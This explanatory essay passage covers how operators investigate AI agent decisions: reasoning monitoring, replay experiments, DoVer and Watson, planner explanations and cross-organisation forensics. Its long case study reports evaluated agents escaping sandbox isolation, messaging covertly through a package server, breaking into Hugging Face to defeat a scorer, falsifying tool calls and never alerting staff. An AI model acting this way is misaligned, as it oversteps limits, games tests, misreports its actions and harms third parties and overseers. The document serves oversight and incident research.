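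Young reports that Baker and colleagues argue that stated reasoning can remain highly informative for monitoring even when it is unfaithful. Gema and colleagues measured how much the reasoning helped in their scenarios by having another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score how far each answer was tailored to the user. When shown the reasoning, the model ranked a randomly chosen tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Leaving out the reasoning lowered this by only 1 to 2 percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points from the reasoning in both cases.

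Those gains may be small partly because a slanted opinion is often visible in the answer itself. Reasoning could help more with an action like the $400 refund, which looks ordinary until someone knows which item the agent thought was damaged.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can omit one influence and still describe other steps that mattered. That is a fair reason not to call the whole text false, but the omitted influence may be the one the retailer needs to remove.

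Another way to test stated reasoning is to edit it. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The effect on the answer varied substantially by task. The retailer could change "coffee machine" to "kettle" in the stored reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the model still paid $400, that sentence did not determine the payment. The test requires a model that accepts edited reasoning, and many hosted models do not.

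### When the provider withholds the reasoning

When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Competitors could use the full text to train their own models. OpenAI also said that if it wanted to monitor the model's thoughts, it could not train the reasoning to use acceptable wording, and that it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. Anthropic began summarising its models' reasoning with Claude 4 in 2025 and gave preventing misuse as a reason.

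These are plausible grounds, but the provider gets most of the monitoring benefit. The operator sees a summary that another model may have written. If a customer note is missing from the summary, the engineer can't tell whether it was also missing from the original reasoning.

An operator who receives no reasoning may miss much more. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs that a model had noticed the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

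The retailer should store whatever the provider returns and label it as full reasoning, a summary or neither. It also helps to store the number of reasoning tokens, which providers often report for billing, because a 100-token summary leaves out far more when the reasoning was 6,000 tokens long than when it was 300.

### What the agent answers afterwards

When someone asks an agent "why did you refund $400?", the harness typically sends the model the conversation so far, ending with the question. The model has no separate record of its reasons, so it generates a new reply from this text. Processing the old text again can recreate some of the internal values behind the original choice, and researchers disagree about how well models can report on such values. But the reply need not depend on them, because the model can usually construct a plausible reason from the visible record alone. *Agentic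 Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook that covers this debate, treats models' self-reports as weak evidence.

The record may also differ from what the model read when it acted. In the $400 refund, the harness had removed the customer's email before the payment. If the email is still missing when the engineer asks why the model paid, the model might answer that the coffee machine was damaged. If she pastes the email into her question, the model might apologise for overlooking it, although it did not receive the email at that step. Both answers would sound reasonable, but neither would reveal the fault in the harness.

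The retailer can test its agent's answers by adding a refund the agent never made to a copy of a conversation, then asking the agent why it made that refund. If the agent justifies the invented refund, its explanations can be entirely reconstructed after the fact. The retailer can also give the real conversation to a different model and ask it to explain the payment as if it had made it. If that account is equally convincing, the first agent's fluency is not evidence that its explanation gives the real reasons for the payment.

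An answer like this is still worth recording as a hypothesis to test. The engineer should not use it to conclude that data are lost or that a repair has worked, because an agent can be wrong about simple facts, as Replit's agent was about the rollback.

### Inferring the reasoning with Watson

Some agents act without writing any reasoning. The operator could instruct such an agent to think step by step, but that changes its input and may change its choices. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, cite research in which asking models to explain their reasoning reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on some tasks. Their program, Watson, leaves the agent alone and works from its stored inputs and outputs:

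1. It sets up a second copy of the model with the same settings.
2. The copy generates about ten lines of reasoning that could lead from the original input to the original output. Some models can fill in text between a given beginning and end. With others, Watson asks for step-by-step reasoning and discards any attempt that ends in a different answer.
3. Watson hides one part of the original input at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the output change.
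4. Another model rejects reasoning that neglects the influential parts or dwells on unimportant ones.
5. A further model summarises what the remaining accounts have in common.

In one example, the model has to pick the morally wrong action from three. The line about taking credit for a colleague's project has an influence score of 0.55 and the line about helping a neighbour fix a car has a score of 0.10, so Watson would reject an explanation that focused on the car.

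Rombaut and colleagues validated Watson mainly by checking whether its accounts helped correct mistakes. In two failed coding tasks, a developer read Watson's account and wrote a hint, and the agent then found the right file. In larger automated tests, a language model wrote the hints. The coding agent AutoCodeRover found the right location in 75 of 103 cases when that model saw Watson's accounts, and in 71 when it saw only the agent's answer. Another agent, OpenHands, found it in 34 and 33 of 57 cases, respectively. Neither gain was statistically significant, nor were the differences on general-knowledge questions.

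Rombaut and colleagues also compared Watson's accounts with the reasoning that Qwen3-8B writes when its reasoning mode is on. In the 307 cases where the model gave the same answer with the mode on and off, the two accounts matched 69.1% of the time. They suggest that Watson's account may be the more accurate one in some of the mismatches. That is possible, but if Watson can be right when the accounts differ, this comparison can't show whether its accounts are true. A stronger test would plant a known cause, as in the hint experiments, and check whether Watson finds it.

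Until someone has done that, the influence scores from step 3 are probably the most useful part for an operator. They come from changing the input and observing the result, although hiding part of a prompt can also make the rest harder to understand. Step 3 needs output probabilities, which some hosted models don't provide.

### Replaying the choice

Replay means running an agent again from a recorded point, with the recorded inputs or with one of them changed. The engineer first has to restore the original conditions, and a list of messages is usually not enough to do that. For this reason, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not use published failure logs in *DoVer* and had to collect new runs, saving the system's state at every step.

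| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The provider has replaced the model behind the same name |
| Settings, including temperature, reasoning effort and length limit | The rerun has less room for reasoning than the original |
| Full input, including system instructions and tool definitions | The engineer tests a text that the model never read |
| Every tool result | The order database has changed since the refund |
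| Random seed, if the service accepts one | The model makes different random choices |
| State of the harness and tools, such as open web pages and the clock | The agent starts from a different situation |

A language model usually chooses each token at random according to calculated probabilities. Temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely tokens, and the random seed determines the sequence of random numbers. The operator of a hosted model may not control either. For example, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 rejects any setting for temperature.

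Identical settings still don't guarantee identical text, partly because computers round numbers. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right would give 1,000, because each 1,004 would round back to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text may then differ. The engineer therefore has to run each version many times and compare how often the action occurs.

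She must also prevent the reruns from sending real money. If the agent repeats a recorded call with the same arguments, the harness can return the stored result. If it makes a new call, the harness needs a simulated service to provide a result. For a question about a single choice, she can avoid most of this work by stopping each rerun when the model proposes its next call.

Longer simulations need realistic tools, because an agent may behave differently if it suspects a test. In one condition of Gema and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2.6 showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 14.1% of runs.

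### Removing a suspect note

Suppose the refund agent's input also contained a note from an old phone call: "Customer unhappy with coffee machine." The engineer suspects this note led to the $400 refund. She reruns the model call 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, keeping everything else the same.

| Version | Proposed the $400 refund | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the note | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
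| Without the note | 3 of 20 | 0.15 |

The difference is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. Its standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 20), or about 0.104. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.95. This formula is only approximate for small samples. Newcombe's method, which suits them better, gives about 0.46 to 0.87, so the effect is large by either method.

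The result is good evidence that the note makes this model much more likely to choose the $400 refund in this context, but weaker evidence about the original run, because the model sometimes makes the same choice without the note. If the observed rates are exact, then out of every 100 runs with the note, 90 produce the refund and 15 would have produced it without the note. Even if all 15 are among the 90, the other 75 refunds depended on the note, so the chance that the original refund depended on it is at least 75 out of 90, or 83%.

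The note may not be the only cause. The harness had also removed the customer's email, and restoring it might prevent the refund even with the note in place. The engineer should test that separately. She should also replace the note with an irrelevant one of similar length, in case the change in length or position affected the choice.

Even if removing the note had made no difference, the note could still have been a cause of the refund. When two notes both complain about the coffee machine, either may be enough to produce the refund, so the refund rate stays high until she removes both. If she tests many parts of the input in turn, one may seem important by chance, so she should repeat the test on that part with fresh reruns.

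The experiment also doesn't show how the model used the note. The model may have treated it as evidence that the machine was faulty or as an instruction to compensate the customer. If the stated reasoning never mentions the note, it probably omits an important influence. The engineer doesn't need to know what happened inside the model to correct the note or stop the harness from including old calls.

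### Testing a diagnosis with DoVer

The engineer in this example chose what to change. DoVer, published at ICLR, automates that work for multi-agent systems. It splits a failed run into separate attempts at the task, and a language model proposes what went wrong in each. It then edits the plan or an instruction at the suspected step, restores the saved state and reruns the system from there. It repeats each test three times.

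Ma and colleagues call a hypothesis validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed, they check whether the agents carried out the edited instruction. A hypothesis is partially validated if the agents usually did so and made clear progress, and refuted if they did so without clear progress. All other results are inconclusive. The table shows the results for three sets of web research tasks.

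| Tasks | Hypotheses tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

In one refuted case, DoVer attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a file and instructed it to open that file. The agent had already opened it, and following the instruction did not help. In an inconclusive case, DoVer instructed the browsing agent to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the agent could scroll only one page at a time. After the researchers added the missing scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three previously inconclusive cases.

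A validated hypothesis can still be wrong, because the rule uses only three reruns and compares them with the original failure rather than with new reruns of the unchanged step. A system that succeeds 30% of the time without any edit would still meet the two-out-of-three rule about 22% of the time.

An edit can also repair a run without removing the fault. Telling the refund agent to "refund the kettle" would prevent the $400 payment whether the cause was the note, the missing email or a misread policy. To find the cause, the engineer should change only the suspected fault and avoid supplying the answer. Ma and colleagues were more interested in repairing failures than in finding their causes, and DoVer repaired them well. It turned about 18% to 28% of the tested attempts in the table into successes, and 49% in a separate set of maths problems. Asking a model to criticise and revise its final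 answer repaired none of the 26 failed runs they used to compare the methods.

### Planners that can solve the altered problem

Some agents use a planner with an explicit model of their world. The model lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires, and its effects and costs. Remote Agent's planner on Deep Space 1 used such a model. An engineer can investigate such a planner's choices by changing the problem and running the planner again.

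In *Explainable Planning* (2017), Fox, Long and Magazzeni list questions that people ask about plans, including why a planner chose one action rather than another. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup and colleagues turn such a question into an extra constraint. The planner solves the constrained problem, and the explanation compares the new plan with the original.

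Suppose a satellite has 80 units of battery energy left before sunrise. Photographing target A takes 30 units, photographing target B takes 50, and sending either picture takes 40. The planner chooses A, which requires 70 units. When an engineer asks why it did not choose B, the software adds the constraint "photograph B and send the picture before sunrise" and searches for a plan. Any such plan would need 90 units, so the software reports that the battery is 10 units short.

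Unlike an LLM agent's account, this answer follows from the same model that produced the plan. It does not need 20 reruns, because the calculation gives the same result every time. If the constrained problem does have a solution, the engineer can compare it with the original plan by the planner's own measure. The solution may even be better, because many planners stop at the first acceptable plan they find. In that case there was no good reason to reject the alternative.

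The engineer may believe that the battery has 100 units left and therefore that photographing B is possible. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, describes how to search in such cases for the smallest correction to a person's model that makes the plan make sense. Here it would be enough to tell her that the battery has 80 units.

The explanation is only as accurate as the planner's model and inputs. If the battery really has 60 units, the planner is wrong about A as well. The engineer also needs the inputs the planner used at the time. For example, Deep Space 1's goal files were mismatched, so an engineer who solved the altered problem on the ground could have explained the wrong plan.

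The retailer could use this approach for part of its refund agent. The language model would identify the damaged item from the customer's message, and an ordinary program would then choose the order and the amount by fixed rules. If the agent refunded $400, the engineer could change the damaged item from "coffee machine" to "kettle" and see whether the program returned $40. If it did, the rules would be working and the mistake would be in the model's entry. She would still need to rerun the model with altered inputs to find out why it entered "coffee machine".

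## Reconstructing an incident across organisations

The retailer's engineer can investigate a refund because the retailer holds most of the records. When an agent gets into another organisation's systems, the evidence is split between companies that may not know they are investigating the same event. This happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not which model it ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they contained an attack.

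According to an OpenAI technical report from August 2026, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned them looked for other ways to pass. They found they could use Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they used leaked credentials and software flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems.

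Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) present the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

### The investigation procedure

An investigation of this kind has five steps:

1. Preserve the records before repairs or routine deletion destroy them.
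2. Put the events from every source on one timeline.
3. Link each outside effect to the agent and the run that caused it.
4. State which records are missing or unreliable, and which conclusions depend on them.
5. Notify those affected.

The fifth step should start as soon as the affected organisation can use the information, for example to replace a stolen password. That may be long before the timeline is complete.

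### Preserving the records

On 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Such measures stop an attack but can erase the evidence, so someone has to copy the records first. OpenAI copied the main message board that day. It also preserved files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and these files soon revealed the connection to Hugging Face.

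Less evidence is available from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the package server that agents had overloaded two days earlier. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, but it told Wijk and colleagues that the replacement erased the messages on the earlier board. They saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the research model that had driven most of the attack. This prevented further harm, but it also stopped the outside investigators and OpenAI's own researchers from rerunning the model with altered inputs. They had to infer from existing records why it had acted as it did.

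### Building one timeline

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it recovered the actions from logs in an outside sandbox the agents had used. OpenAI's transcripts recorded what the agents did and wrote but gave only approximate start and end times for each run.

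Wijk and colleagues estimated the times in between. They looked for places where an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and spread the other steps evenly between them. If an agent sees 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, the method gives each step half a minute and puts step 120 at 10:10. But if step 101 actually took 20 minutes, step 120 happened at about 10:23. They checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

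Their times for three main events agree closely with OpenAI's:

| Event (times in UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find working Hugging Face credentials, 10 July | About 09:40 | 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server discloses internal data, 11 July | About 04:40 | 04:38 |
| Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server, 11 July | About 16:00 | 16:07 |

The agreement is reassuring, but the two columns may not be fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the companies' timelines. For the first event, Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. A shared timeline should keep both figures, with their sources, until someone checks the original message.

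### From an outside effect to a run

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the outside account and contacted it again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realised the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its own investigation.

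These shared details linked the companies, but the investigators still had to find the individual runs. The copy of the message board contained about 1.2 million relevant entries. Most were fragments of files, because the agents wrote their messages as folder names and had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Once reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

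Wijk and colleagues tested whether the transcripts were complete by drawing 100 random messages and searching for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and only the responsible agent for another six. They concluded that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the messages. That is probably right, but with one message in 100 untraced, the true share could be as low as about 95%.

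An earlier version of this test led OpenAI to supply more transcripts. It had first supplied about 285, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Using that set, Wijk and colleagues could trace only 3 of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face to their authors. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the first set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by searching for the message board's address.

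The investigators could not read all this in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and rate the passages it found. They then read a selection themselves. One search produced the estimate that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. The analysis used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

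GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in its analysis, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It once failed to point out that an agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught it. A second model from another company would have been a useful check.

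### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's technical report describes the attack much the same way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and as solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and stated reasoning can leave out what influenced a choice.

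The agents' behaviour is stronger evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task, so they had little reason to steal answers. But they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they did not simply submit the calculated answers. They were attacking Hugging Face to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not actually running.

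The impossible tasks clearly contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then continued. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

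The reason the agents were so willing to do this is less certain. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour increased during training. That is a plausible cause, but the independent investigation did not cover it, so nobody outside the company has published a check of it.

### Stating what is missing

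Wijk and colleagues list the gaps in their evidence unusually fully. The main ones are these:

| Gap | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|
| Most transcripts lack a small part of the run, often because the agent's container was reset | Just under 10% of the activity on the board |
| Agents also communicated through other channels | Plans that never appeared on the main board |
| At least 96 transcripts contain tool calls that agents had falsified | Whether any agent hid something more serious than the small tests found |
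| Agents had administrator access by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board | Whether they deleted or changed messages |
| Many agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July for unknown reasons | What they would have done next |

The falsified tool calls are a particular problem because the transcript shows a command that never ran or a result that the command never produced. The investigators' first search for deception missed them. They found no large-scale falsification, and the steps an agent took to set up the falsification were visible in its transcript. But if an agent had removed all traces, the falsification would be hard to find. The remedy is a record that the agent cannot reach, as described earlier for the payment gateway.

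OpenAI set the period for the independent report as 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The report is therefore not evidence for OpenAI's account of either.

### Notifying those affected

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its own agents were likely involved and announced this publicly the next day. OpenAI also reported the flaws in the package server to its maker, JFrog.

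A notice should give the recipient details it can look up in its own logs, such as times in UTC, account names, server addresses and the identifiers of stolen credentials. It should also say what the agent read or changed and what the sender has not yet established. Notices should also go to the owners of any accounts the agent used along the way. In July, these owners included a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose sandbox the agents had taken over, and the owner of the outside account where the agents stored files.

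### Measuring the detection delay

Two other cases from 2026 took longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached other organisations' systems during evaluations, in incidents dating back to April.

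| Case | First action | Company learned of it | Notice or disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, after 9 days | 20 July, the same day |
| Medicare | 18 June | August, after 44 to 74 days | 10 September, after 84 days |
| Anthropic | April | By 30 July | 30 July, 91 to 120 days after the first breach |

Anthropic's disclosure date gives only an upper limit on the detection delay, since the company could have discovered the breaches earlier. In the Medicare case, between 10 and 40 days passed after OpenAI knew. An organisation that hears sooner can close the route the agent used and warn the people whose data it opened, even though nobody can undo the reading of a confidential file.

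In the Hugging Face case, the needed records existed, and staff had seen some of them before the intrusion. In May, an internal team at OpenAI observed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, 14 days before the intrusion, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages at the time.

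Records probably existed in the other two cases too. OpenAI could give the exact day of an access it learned of weeks later, so someone's log from June must have survived. Anthropic could date its earliest breach to April. The delays therefore seem to have occurred mainly because people didn't search the records or didn't recognise what they showed. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had nothing left from 18 June by August, whereas the AI Act's six-month minimum retention period would have covered all three cases.

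OpenAI now has programs that monitor its models' reasoning and actions, and it expects staff to pause an experiment if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim when it already knew what to look for.

### Who holds which records

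OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents in July, so it had their instructions, reasoning and tool calls in one place. The records are more scattered when a business rents a model. Suppose the retailer's agent logs in to a supplier's system and downloads other customers' prices:

| Organisation | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The model's full reasoning, if it kept it | Knowledge of the supplier and of what the agent was allowed to do |
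| Retailer, as operator | The prompt, the tool calls and the permissions | The hidden reasoning, and what the supplier's server did with each request |
| Supplier, as affected party | The account used, the files opened and the times | The identity of the agent, its instructions and its reasons |

The organisation that suffers the damage usually has the least information about its cause. The retailer can negotiate access to the developer's records in its contract, but the supplier has no contract with the developer and may not know which developer to ask. The supplier may also hesitate to send its logs to the retailer, which could be at fault.

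### Proposals for joining the records

Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers and activity logs in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). If each request carried an identifier, the supplier could send the retailer the identifier from its log, and the retailer could look up the run. Neither would have to search for matching times or stolen credentials.

The identifier has to be hard to fake, so a gateway that the agent cannot control should attach and sign it. The agents on the July message board chose their own names, and on 13 July one of them accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, and at least 19 had published a key by the end of that day.

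Even a signed identifier would have been of limited use to Hugging Face. The agents reached it partly through the Modal customer's sandbox and with other people's credentials, so an identifier that OpenAI attached at its own network boundary could have been lost on the way. Identifiers will help most when an agent makes a mistake through the normal route, such as sending a supplier 500 duplicate orders.

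An identifier shows which agent acted but not who authorised the action. Mishra and colleagues propose gateways that pass on this information with the request. For example, a returns manager might authorise the retailer's agent to spend up to $15 on collecting one kettle. When that agent hands the job to a courier company's agent, the gateway attaches these limits and the manager's name. If the courier's agent tries to book three collections, the gateway can refuse the extra two and log the attempt.

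Of 30 randomly chosen runs of the July agents, 9 had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, which no person had authorised to direct the others. Delegation records would have shown this chain of command if the agents had handed over work through a gateway, but they used a channel they had built themselves. An operator who relies on delegation records has to block or monitor every other route between its agents.

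The third proposal is to give independent investigators access to the records. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out or at least review these investigations.

The July investigation shows that this can work, since the outsiders discovered that the first set of transcripts was incomplete. But it depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about the text. An investigator with a legal right to the records would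 not face the same pressure.

### Objections

If a person's agent had a permanent identifier, every shop and clinic it contacted could recognise the same customer. An operator can prevent this by giving each run a new random identifier and keeping the list that connects identifiers to customers. A clinic with a complaint could then ask about one run without learning anything about the others. The operator could still link all of a customer's runs, so privacy also depends on how long it keeps the list and who may search it.

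Companies also object that full records reveal trade secrets. OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained and used the research model, and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could still read the unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises and paraphrase other passages. They state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This arrangement is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust the investigators' account of what was removed.

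The July incident directly supports the security objection. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. A shared archive of incident records could help attackers in the same way. Investigators should therefore keep the evidence on a separate system that no agent under test can reach, and replace passwords and keys with fingerprints before sharing it. They can tell the software's maker how an attack worked and give the public only a general description until the flaw is fixed.

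The objection about surveillance is harder to answer. If every operator has to keep complete logs, there will be a detailed record of what people ask their agents to do, and governments will have a reason to demand access to it. The law could leave the logs with the operators and let authorities see only those connected with a specified incident. It would still have to settle how long operators keep them, because deleting logs early protects users but would have destroyed the evidence in the Medicare case. An operator could delete the text of ordinary conversations after a few weeks and keep only the time, target, identifier and permission of each outside action for longer. Investigators could still establish which run opened a file in June, but they might not be able to find out why.
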